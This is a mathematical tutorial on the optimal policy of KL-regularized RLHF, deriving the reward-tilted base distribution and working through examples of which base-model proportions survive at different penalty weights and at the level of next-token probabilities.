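# What the optimal policy of KL-regularized reinforcement learning retains of the base model's distribution

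## The base model, the reward and the penalty

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train it to produce responses that earn a high score from a reward function, often a second network fitted to people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The classical form of RLHF also penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, which is called the base model, or reference, and written π_ref. The model being trained is called the policy and written π.

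To predict the next word of an essay well, a model has to take account of whether the writer has so far spelled "colour" or "color". A reward for factual accuracy is the same for both spellings. The best possible policy for that reward and the KL penalty has a closed form, which is the base model's distribution reweighted by the reward. We can therefore work out exactly whether this policy would still use each spelling as often as the base model did, and whether its choice would still depend on the spelling earlier in the essay.

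### What training on text aims at

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Similarly, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y.

Training on text minimizes the log loss: at each position, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Why should this produce a faithful distribution, and not just a good guess at the likeliest token? Take a context after which the next token is A with true probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A model that gives A the probability q has the expected loss

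−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

The derivative is zero only at q = 0.8, where the loss is 0.500 (with natural logarithms). The loss is higher when the forecast is underconfident (0.693 at q = 0.5) or overconfident (0.640 at q = 0.95). It grows without limit as q approaches 1, because B still occurs one time in five while its forecast probability approaches zero.

The same holds with any number of tokens. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) writes the loss as a sum over positions and shows that each term reaches its lower bound only if the model's conditional distribution equals the true one in every context. This makes log loss strictly proper, which *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines as being minimized only by the true distribution. The squared-error Brier score is also strictly proper, but log loss depends only on the probability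 of the token that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof that every proper loss with that feature is equivalent to log loss.

All of this describes the minimum of the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a network reaches that minimum, and it doesn't cover contexts that never occur in training. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) could compare networks' predictions with the exact conditional probabilities because they generated the sequences themselves. They trained 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each and withheld certain sequences from training. On the withheld sequences, the models' error was about ten times the average over all positions, though still far below that of a random baseline.

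The analysis of the second stage does not require an accurate base model, because the penalty is defined relative to π_ref as it is, errors included. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that π_ref is usually a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which is further log-loss training on example responses. In that case, the target of its fine-tuning was the distribution of the examples rather than that of raw text.

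### The distance in the penalty

In the example with A and B, the model that answered 50/50 had a loss of 0.693 where 0.500 was possible. The excess, 0.193, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. With p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.5, 0.5) this gives 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

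KL divergence is not symmetric. Exchanging p and q in the example changes the value only slightly, to 0.223, but the difference can be much larger when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability. If p always produces A and q produces A half the time, KL(p || q) is log 2, or 0.693, while KL(q || p) is infinite, because q can produce an outcome that p never produces.

The order therefore matters, and the two stages of training use opposite orders. Log loss on text minimizes KL(data || model), with the model under training second. The penalty in reinforcement learning is KL(π || π_ref), known as reverse KL, with the model under training first. This penalty stays finite if the policy drops a response that the base model sometimes produces, but it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has probability zero under the base model.

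### The objective

The second stage maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ),

where the expectation runs over prompts x from the training set and responses y from the policy, with the divergence averaged over the same prompts. The number β ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. Since the divergence is itself an average under the policy, one can also read J as the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Each response earns its reward minus a charge for how much more likely the policy has made it.

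Consider a single prompt with two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and a base model that gives each of them probability 1/2. Here is J for three policies at three weights:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 | J at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half the time (base model) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A four times in five | 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
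| Always A | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −0.39 |

A different policy scores highest in each column. At β = 0.1 the reward dominates, and the best of the three policies drops B altogether. At β = 2 even the moderate policy scores lower than the unchanged base model. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), β determines "how much reward is needed to justify departing" from the base model by a given distance.

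The reward is the reason for running the second stage. The penalty is justified because the reward is a stand-in for something else. A learned reward model is trained on only certain kinds of text, and its scores mean little elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, and near the region where the quality of the language is known to be reasonable.

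The strength of these reasons depends on the reward. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) points out that the reward may also be a program, such as one that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Such a program isn't learned from data, so the policy can't move outside the region it was trained on, and the first reason for the penalty largely disappears. Some developers omit the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four works from 2025 that report better performance at β = 0. The base model is then only the starting point for training, and its distribution no longer appears in the objective.

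### Which pasts a predictor has to tell apart

A base model's predictions depend on the history (the prompt and the tokens so far), but rarely on every detail of it. To ask which of these dependencies survive reinforcement learning, we first need a way to identify the ones that prediction requires.

A very small language illustrates the idea. It consists of sequences of 0s and 1s in which no two 1s are adjacent. After a 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. After a 1, it is always 0. In the long run, one symbol in three is a 1. This language is usually called the Golden Mean Process, and it is the first worked example in *The Elusive Present* (Ara, James and Crutchfield, 2015).

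If a history ends in 0, the probability that it continues with 0, 1, 0 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4. If it ends in 1, the same continuation has probability 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Only the first factor depends on the history, and only on its last symbol; the later factors depend on the continuation itself. This is true of every continuation, however long. Two histories with the same last symbol therefore give every continuation the same probability, so the last symbol is enough for prediction. For that purpose, the 144 permitted histories of length ten fall into two classes, those ending in 0 and those ending in 1.

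The lowest average loss a predictor can reach on the first symbol is 0.918 bits, the entropy of the long-run frequencies. After that, the next symbol has one bit of uncertainty after a 0 and none after a 1, so the lowest average loss falls to 0.667 bits. A longer context does not lower it further. When Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on the process, the loss by position converged to this pattern, dropping once after the first symbol and then staying flat.

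A summary of the history is a sufficient statistic if it predicts the future as well as the whole history does. The last symbol is a sufficient statistic. The last two symbols are too, but they include unnecessary information, since they distinguish histories ending in 00 from histories ending in 10, even though both give the same prediction. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, as the last symbol can be computed from the last two.

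Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, found the minimal sufficient statistic for processes in general. Two histories belong to the same class exactly when they give the same distribution over futures. These classes are the causal states of the process (ending in 0 and ending in 1, in the example), and the statistic is the class to which a history belongs. It is sufficient by construction. It is also minimal, because a summary that merges histories from two different causal states has to forecast with an average of their distributions. That average is more uncertain than the two distributions are on average, so the summary predicts worse. A summary that predicts as well as the causal states may therefore split them but cannot merge them, leaving aside histories of probability zero.

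"Futures" means whole futures, not just the next token. Suppose two prompts ask for the same long summary, but one asks for the last line in French and the other asks for it in German. A model could give identical next-token probabilities after both for several hundred tokens, but merging the two histories on that basis would get the last line wrong. The no-two-1s process is too simple to show this difference, because its two causal states already give different probabilities for the next symbol.

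It is also unusually simple because a short window suffices. In a hidden Markov process, an unobserved state changes at random and emits the visible tokens. The belief state is the posterior distribution over the hidden states, given the history. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sufficient statistic of the past, though not always a minimal one, since a model may contain redundant hidden states.

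In the Even Process, 1s come only in blocks of even length. Its generator has two hidden states, one between pairs of 1s and one in the middle of a pair. A single 0 reveals that the generator is between pairs. But if a sequence has contained only 1s so far, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the generator is between pairs when the number of 1s is odd, and 2/3 when it is even. This probability is always enough to predict the next symbol as well as the full sequence would, while no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough.

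Causal states capture the information a predictor needs to get the entire future right, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call "the hardest job". Maximizing a reward is usually an easier job, because the reward may not depend on most of what separates one causal state from another. The penalty makes the optimal policy depend on the base model as well, and therefore on some of the distinctions that the reward leaves out.

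### Optimum, training run, activations

Whether a model "still has" the base model's distribution after reinforcement learning can mean three things, which are easy to confuse. The example of the essay with "colour" and "color" shows how they differ.

The base model, the reward and β determine the optimal policy, so one can calculate from them how often it writes "colour" and after which histories, without considering any network.

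Training may not reach the optimal policy. A real run has a finite number of steps and a noisy sample of responses, and sometimes its loss has a different optimum from the objective above. A trained policy could write "color" everywhere even though the optimal policy keeps both spellings in the base model's proportions. Checking for such a difference requires measuring the trained policy's probabilities and comparing them with those calculated for the optimal policy.

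A network's activations, its internal numbers, can encode information that its output does not depend on. A policy that writes "color" everywhere may still encode how the essay's author spells, and recovering that information with a classifier would not show that the output depends on it. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed this in small hidden Markov worlds, where they could calculate the belief state exactly. After some kinds of training, information that the reward ignored could still be decoded from the activations, although the network's decisions no longer responded to it.

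## Finding the optimal policy and what it leaves unchanged

For any reward and any β above 0, exactly one policy maximizes the objective J, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. The same algebra shows how much lower J is for any other policy, which is useful when a training run stops short of the optimum.

### Deriving the tilted distribution

J is an average over prompts, and an unrestricted policy can answer each prompt without regard to the others. We can therefore solve for one prompt at a time and leave x out of the notation. As a sum over responses,

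J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the product in square brackets does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β). Dividing the product by Z gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

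π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now replace the product in J with Z π*(y). The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. What remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The policy appears only in the second term, which is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the unique maximizer, and its score is β log Z.

We can check this against the earlier example of two equally likely responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. At β = 1, Z is (e + 1)/2, or 1.859, and the best possible score is log 1.859 = 0.620. The optimal policy answers A with probability 0.731. The policy that answers A four times in five scores 0.607, rounded to 0.61 in the earlier table, and its divergence from the optimum is 0.013. The unchanged base model scores 0.500, and its divergence is 0.120. In both cases the score and the divergence add up to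 0.620.

Most papers derive the formula differently. *EXACT* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to 1, sets the derivative to zero, and uses the strict concavity of the objective to show that the solution is the only maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses only the fact that KL divergence is non-negative and equals zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so he needs neither derivatives nor concavity. He also states that the result requires Z to be finite. This is always true if the reward has an upper bound or if there are finitely many possible responses, as there are when responses have a maximum length.

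Papers differ on whether a larger β means a stronger or a weaker KL penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) weights the penalty by 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty.

### What other policies lose

Subtracting J(π) from the best possible score gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π || π*).

This is an equality, so it holds for policies far from the optimum as well as those close to it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses it to restate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as minimizing the policy's divergence from π*, whereas the penalty itself measures the policy's divergence from the base model.

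The identity also applies to a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum for a learned reward, but we judge the result by the reward we really wanted, with the same β. The loss is then β times the divergence from the learned reward's optimal policy to the intended reward's optimal policy.

When β is small, a policy can score close to the maximum and still be far from π*. If a policy's score is within 0.01 of the maximum, its divergence from π* is at most 0.01 at β = 1, but could be as much as 1 at β = 0.01. A developer who watches only the score could therefore miss a large change in the distribution.

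*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves a version for decisions made in steps. The loss is β times the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the policy itself reaches, so a mistake in a situation it never reaches adds nothing to the loss.

### Responses with the same reward

Suppose the prompt asks what makes rubies red, the reward is a score for factual accuracy, and the base model has only four possible responses. The first says that chromium gives rubies their "colour", and the second is identical except that it spells the word "color". The third and fourth also use "color", but the third wrongly names copper, and the fourth says only "some metal", which earns half the reward of a correct answer.

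| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(r) | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, "colour" | 0.40 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.547 | 0.798 |
| Chromium, "color" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.137 | 0.199 |
| Copper, "color" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.151 | 0.00003 |
| Some metal, "color" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.166 | 0.0027 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.989 for β = 1, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fifth column. For β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10r) instead of exp(r), and Z is about 11,043.

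Both chromium responses become more likely as β falls, but one stays exactly four times as likely as the other. To see why, take the log-odds of any two responses y and y′ under π*. Z is the same for both and cancels:

log( π*(y) / π*(y′) ) = log( π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ) + ( r(y) − r(y′) ) / β.

The optimal policy's log-odds between two responses are the base model's log-odds plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep their base ratio at every β above 0. When the rewards differ, the ratio can change substantially. For example, the base model gives "chromium" with "colour" twice the probability of "some metal". Their rewards differ by 0.5, which multiplies this ratio by 1.65 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

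The same equation shows that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change π*, and neither does multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive number. Because the added constant has no effect, the reward can be recovered from π* only up to a constant for each prompt, as the section on direct preference optimization explains.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the optimum as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. That is accurate if "preserving" refers to the proportions among responses with the same reward. For example, among the fully correct answers, the optimal policy writes "colour" 80% of the time, just as the base model does.

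The overall frequency of "colour" can still change. The base model writes "colour" in 40% of its answers to this prompt. The optimal policy writes it in 55% at β = 1 and in 80% at β = 0.1, even though the reward does not depend on spelling. The base model's mistakes in this example all use "color", so making mistakes rarer also makes that spelling rarer. Comparing overall frequencies before and after training would wrongly suggest that the reward favoured British spelling. Comparing only answers with equal rewards avoids this error.

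The result also depends on the rewards being exactly equal. If a learned reward model scored "color" 0.1 higher for no good reason, the 4:1 ratio between the correct answers would fall to 3.6:1 at β = 1 and to about 1.5:1 at β = 0.1, and it would reverse at a still smaller β. Small, accidental differences in reward therefore matter more when the penalty is weak.

Even when two answers have exactly the same reward, a trained policy may not keep the base model's ratio between them. Moving all of the optimal policy's probability for the correct answer with "color" to the one with "colour" leaves the average reward unchanged, so the whole loss comes from the KL penalty. By the identity for J(π*) − J(π), this loss is 0.152 at β = 1 but only 0.022 at β = 0.1, where the best possible score is 0.931. At β = 0.1, the objective therefore favours keeping both spellings only slightly.

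*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) notes that models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one way of earning a high reward and stop exploring others that may be equally good, and that this departs from the theoretical optimum. The small loss in the ruby example makes this departure less surprising, but it doesn't explain why training moves towards one response.

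### Responses the base model rarely or never gives

If π_ref(y) is zero, then π*(y) is zero too, whatever the reward. Multiplication cannot create a response that the base model never gives.

A language model's final step normally gives every token a positive probability, so exact zeros are uncommon unless the developer blocks some tokens. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that, with such a base model, the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability and cannot collapse to a few. This is mathematically correct, but the guarantee is weak because the probability can be very small. At β = 0.1, the copper answer in the table has a probability of about one in 37,000.

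A small β can in principle make even a very rare response common if its reward is high enough. Suppose the base model gives a correct proof with probability one in a billion, the proof has reward 1, and everything else has reward 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the proof's odds by about 22,000, but its probability is still only about one in 45,000. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the optimal policy gives the proof about a third of the time. However, a training run has to sample the proof before it can learn from its reward, and the formula for the optimal policy does not include that difficulty.

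*SAGE* (2026) argues that the KL penalty limits exploration because the optimal policy raises a response's probability only in proportion to its probability under the base model. The paper also claims that this multiplicative form tends to concentrate probability on responses the base model already favours. The formula supports the point about proportion, but it doesn't by itself imply concentration. If a common correct answer and a rare one receive equal rewards, their probabilities are multiplied by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the rare answer becomes less likely relative to the common one after training, either the reward favours common answers or training didn't reach the optimum.

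### The base model's log-probability as part of the reward

The KL divergence in the penalty consists of two parts, and separating them gives another form of the objective:

J(π) = E[ r(y) + β log π_ref(y) ] + β H(π).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. So the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward for text to which the base model assigns high probability. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) uses this split, treating r + β log π_ref as the reward of an ordinary entropy-regularized problem.

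*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) writes the reward used in token-by-token training in the same way. The reward for each token is β times its log-probability under the base model, and the last token's reward also includes r. Over a whole response, these log-probability terms add up to β log π_ref(y).

In this form, the two correct answers about rubies are no longer tied. At β = 1, their effective rewards are 0.084 for "colour" and −1.303 for "color", a difference of log 4, or 1.386. At β = 0.1, the difference is ten times smaller, but the entropy bonus is also ten times weaker. The difference therefore has the same effect on the policy, and the ratio stays at 4:1 even when the penalty is weak.

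An entropy bonus without the base model's log-probability would lead to a different optimal policy. Dymetman shows that the entropy-bonus and KL-regularized objectives are the same, apart from a constant, when the base model gives every response the same probability. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r/β), so responses with equal reward become equally likely. A developer who replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus would therefore be training toward a 1:1 ratio of "colour" to "color" among the correct answers. Other changes to the loss can also move the optimum, and a later section explains how to detect them.

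The reward can also be the base model's own log-probability. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that the optimum is then π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalized. The base model gives one of the two correct answers a higher probability, so that answer gets a higher reward. The ratio of their probabilities rises from 4:1 in the base model to 16:1 at β = 1, and to about four million to one at β = 0.1. This reward does produce the concentration that *SAGE* describes.

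### Where the formula came from

Physicists know distributions of this form as Boltzmann or Gibbs distributions. In control theory, Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2006) arrived at the form independently. In Todorov's problems, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains, the controller chooses the probabilities of a system's next state and is penalized by the KL divergence from how the system would move by itself. Without this penalty, it would send the system to the most desirable state. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) notes that the uncontrolled system gives physically forbidden moves probability zero. It makes sense that the optimum cannot use those moves, whereas a low probability under a language model may only reflect its training text. Ziebart (2010) derived the case with a uniform base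 distribution. In the same year, Peters and colleagues limited the KL divergence between a new policy's behaviour and earlier experience, and again obtained exponential weights. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) brought much of this work together and showed that the equivalence with probabilistic inference is exact when actions have deterministic results, as in plain text generation, where the chosen token determines the next history. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tuned language models then largely rediscovered the formula.

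### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and renormalizes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, treats the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior.

Their derivation sets β = 1 and introduces a yes-or-no variable called optimality, which is "yes" with probability exp(r) for a response with reward r. Conditioning the base model on optimality being "yes" then gives π*. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, they assume that rewards are never positive. This is a minor restriction if rewards have an upper bound, because we can subtract that bound from every reward without changing π*.

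In the ruby example, the definition gives a procedure for sampling from π*. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives 0 for both chromium answers, −1 for copper and −0.5 for "some metal". The procedure draws answers from the base model and, at β = 1, keeps every chromium answer, copper with probability 0.368 and "some metal" with probability 0.607. The answers that remain follow π* exactly. The procedure keeps 73% of the draws at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0.1. It keeps both spellings of the correct answer at the same rate, so their ratio stays 4:1.

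The best argument for the Bayesian reading is that it makes it possible to reach the optimum without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models whose weights cannot be changed. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel and uses a separate network to predict each attempt's future reward. As the attempts proceed, it drops those with poor prospects and copies those with good ones. With exact predictions and enough attempts, the result would converge to π*. The method beat prompting alone on three benchmarks: online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. With enough computation, it also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

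These results show that the posterior is a useful guide, but not that the method sampled from it accurately. The network learns to predict the ordinary average of future rewards, while the theory requires an average of exponentiated rewards. When only one answer is needed, the method can also keep the attempt with the highest reward instead of drawing one at random from π*.

A second advantage of the Bayesian view, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out, is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A model may disappoint because the target was wrong or because training approximated it poorly, and the remedies differ. The target need not be defined by a reward in the usual sense. To stop a model from swearing, for example, one can set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and renormalize the rest, which preserves the ratios between the remaining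 texts' probabilities. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats RLHF as a special case of this broader approach, which he calls distribution matching.

They also claim that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes the divergence, rather than because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning get comparable results. This is a good reason to think of π* as the target of training. But the algebra at the start of this section already shows that π* is the target without using priors or evidence, so this doesn't show that the exponentiated reward is evidence of anything.

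In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood is the probability of something that was observed. In RLHF, the likelihood is defined from a reward the developer chooses, and nobody observes "optimality". For some rewards, though, the likelihood is still the probability of something that could be observed. For example, suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would find y inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r/β) is that probability, and π* is the base model's distribution given that a reader found the text inoffensive. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards from log-probabilities for this reason.

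When β is not 1, even this reward no longer corresponds to a single observation. If readers would accept one text with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, one approval should multiply the odds of the first text against the second by 3. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, as if ten independent readers had all approved. If there was only one reader, or none, the policy favors the first text far more strongly than the evidence supports.

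Many rewards don't correspond to any clear condition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a score for how beautiful people find an image. A model could earn a high score by depicting a more beautiful world, by catering to a particular rater's taste, or by imitating someone who wants that rater's approval. The posterior is well defined in every case, but it may be unclear what the base model has been conditioned on.

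*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) objects more generally to treating exponentiated rewards as inference. It addresses the full reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent must learn how an unknown system works. The objection is weaker for a single prompt with a known base model and reward function, since there is no unknown system to explore.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that expected reward during RLHF rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. For small changes, the closed form implies a similar relation between optimal policies with different values of β. The gain in reward is approximately σ √(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base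 model. For the rubies at β = 1, this gives a gain of 0.173, compared with the exact gain of 0.166. But Bai and colleagues measured policies partway through training, which need not be optimal for any β.

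## From whole responses to next-token probabilities

The formula for π* gives the probability of a complete response, but a language model produces a response one token at a time. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, conclude that drawing whole responses from π* is the same as drawing tokens one by one from its next-token probabilities. To find those probabilities, we sum π* over everything that could follow each token. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses can also be calculated token by token, as the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the histories that the first distribution produces.

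### Summing over continuations

Suppose the reward comes at the end of the response. The probability that the optimal policy's response begins with the tokens of history h is the sum of π* over all complete responses that begin that way. Every term in the sum contains the base probability of reaching h, so we can take it outside:

π*(h) = π_ref(h) E[ exp(r/β) | h ] / Z.

The expectation runs over the base model's continuations of h. The soft value puts it on the same scale as the reward:

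V(h) = β log E[ exp(r/β) | h ].

For a finished response there is nothing left to average, and V is simply the reward. Dividing π*(h, a) by π*(h) gives the probability of the next token a, and Z cancels:

π*(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) exp( ( V(h,a) − V(h) ) / β ).

Here V(h,a) is the soft value after adding token a. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula this way and credits Yang and Klein (2021) with an earlier version.

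The base model affects the optimal policy's next-token probabilities both directly, through its own next-token probabilities, and through V(h,a), which depends on its distribution over whole continuations. Knowing the base model's next-token probabilities is therefore not enough to work out the optimal policy's.

### Two tokens that can both succeed

Suppose a response begins with token A or token B, and the base model gives each probability 1/2. The response gets reward 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The base model succeeds 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

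At β = 1, the expectation of exp(r) is 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.172 after A and 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.546 after B. The optimal policy therefore starts with A with probability 1.172 / (1.172 + 2.546) = 0.315.

| β | Soft value after A | Soft value after B | Optimal probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.904 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.935 | 0.315 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.989 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.100 |

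At small β, both soft values approach 1 because the policy can get full reward after either token, yet the probability of A tends to 0.1. To succeed for certain after A, the policy has to rule out 90% of the base model's continuations, which incurs a KL penalty of β log 10, or about 2.3β. After B, the penalty is only about 0.1β. Both penalties shrink with β, but so does the penalty for changing the first token's probability, so their relative sizes stay the same.

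Whole responses with equal reward still keep their base ratio. Successful responses that begin with A have a total base probability of 0.05, and those that begin with B have 0.45, so their ratio stays at 1:9 for every β. The ratio between the tokens A and B moves from 1:1 towards 1:9 as failed responses lose probability. Two next tokens keep their base ratio only if their soft values are equal; it isn't enough that both can lead to full reward.

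The usual method for making a model follow a rule, according to *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024), blocks every token that would break the rule and rescales the remaining probabilities. It doesn't account for how likely each remaining token is to lead to a response that follows the rule. If the rule is that the response must succeed, this method leaves A and B at 1/2 each, because success is still possible after either one. It blocks only later tokens that would make the response fail. Every response then succeeds, but half begin with A, compared with a tenth of the base model's successful responses.

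Lowering the sampling temperature causes a similar problem. It raises each next-token probability to a power greater than 1 and renormalizes, which can give a different result from doing the same to whole-response probabilities. Suppose now that A always leads to the same continuation, while B leads to ten equally likely ones. The single response with A has a base probability of 0.5, and each of the ten with B has 0.05. Squaring these and renormalizing gives A a probability of 0.909, whereas squaring the two next-token probabilities and renormalizing leaves A at 0.5. The squared whole-response distribution is the optimum at β = 1 when the reward is the base model's own log-probability, the case that Tomihari and Sato studied. Lowering the temperature at each token would not reach that optimum here. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) show in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*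 that the two methods agree when the correction for the rest of the response is the same for every candidate token.

### The best score from here on

V(h) is an average over the base model's continuations, but it also equals the best score that any policy can achieve from h onwards, counting the final reward minus the penalty on all the tokens still to come. *PITA* (2025) proves this by working back from the last token. At that point, each possible token leads to a known reward, so choosing a token is the same problem as choosing a whole response, and the best score is again β log Z. This score then serves as the reward for the choice one token earlier:

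V(h) = β log Σ π_ref(a|h) exp( V(h,a)/β ),

with the sum over tokens a. In the example at β = 1, the optimal policy raises the chance of success after A from 0.1 to 0.232. Its expected reward is 0.232 and its divergence from the base model is 0.073, and the difference is 0.159, the soft value in the table.

The ordinary average reward of the base model's continuations is a poor substitute for V when β is small. This average is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Using these averages in the formula gives A a probability of 0.310 at β = 1, close to the correct 0.315, but 0.0003 at β = 0.1, where the correct value is 0.1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes ordinary from regularized values, and notes that the regularized values include future KL penalties.

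The average of exp(r/β) over base continuations gives the best score only because each token fixes the next history. When an agent rolls dice or queries an unpredictable website, its action doesn't fix the next history. The policy can't make favorable results more likely, so the soft value before the roll or query is the ordinary average of the soft values after each possible result.

### Rewards that add up along the sequence

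Some rewards arrive during the response, such as a small penalty for each token or each repeated phrase. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2025) shows that the timing of the rewards does not change the optimal policy as long as each response's total reward stays the same. When we multiply the next-token formulas for a whole response, each intermediate soft value appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave the total reward and a constant for the prompt. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a final reward does not determine how much credit each token should get.

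With rewards of this kind, V(h) is the reward already received plus the soft value of the rewards still to come. The reward already received appears in both V(h,a) and V(h), so it cancels, leaving only the new token's reward and the soft values of future rewards.

We can work this out exactly for the language in which no two 1s are adjacent. Suppose the base model generates this language, each 1 earns a reward of 1, and β = 1. A policy based only on the immediate reward would choose 1 after a 0 with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731. But a 1 forces the next symbol to be 0, so choosing it also rules out a reward on the next step.

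Let u₀(n) be the base model's average of exp(future reward) when the history ends in 0 and n symbols remain, and let u₁(n) be the same for a history ending in 1. Then

u₀(n+1) = ½ u₀(n) + ½ e u₁(n), and u₁(n+1) = u₀(n).

When many symbols remain, each extra symbol multiplies both averages by the same factor λ. Substituting this into the two equations gives λ² = λ/2 + e/2, so λ = 1.442. The optimal probability of a 1 after a 0 is then (e/2)/λ², or 0.653.

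| Chance of a 1 after a 0 | Reward per symbol | KL per symbol | Score per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (base model) | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.653 (optimum) | 0.395 | 0.029 | 0.366 |
| 0.731 (immediate reward only) | 0.422 | 0.064 | 0.358 |

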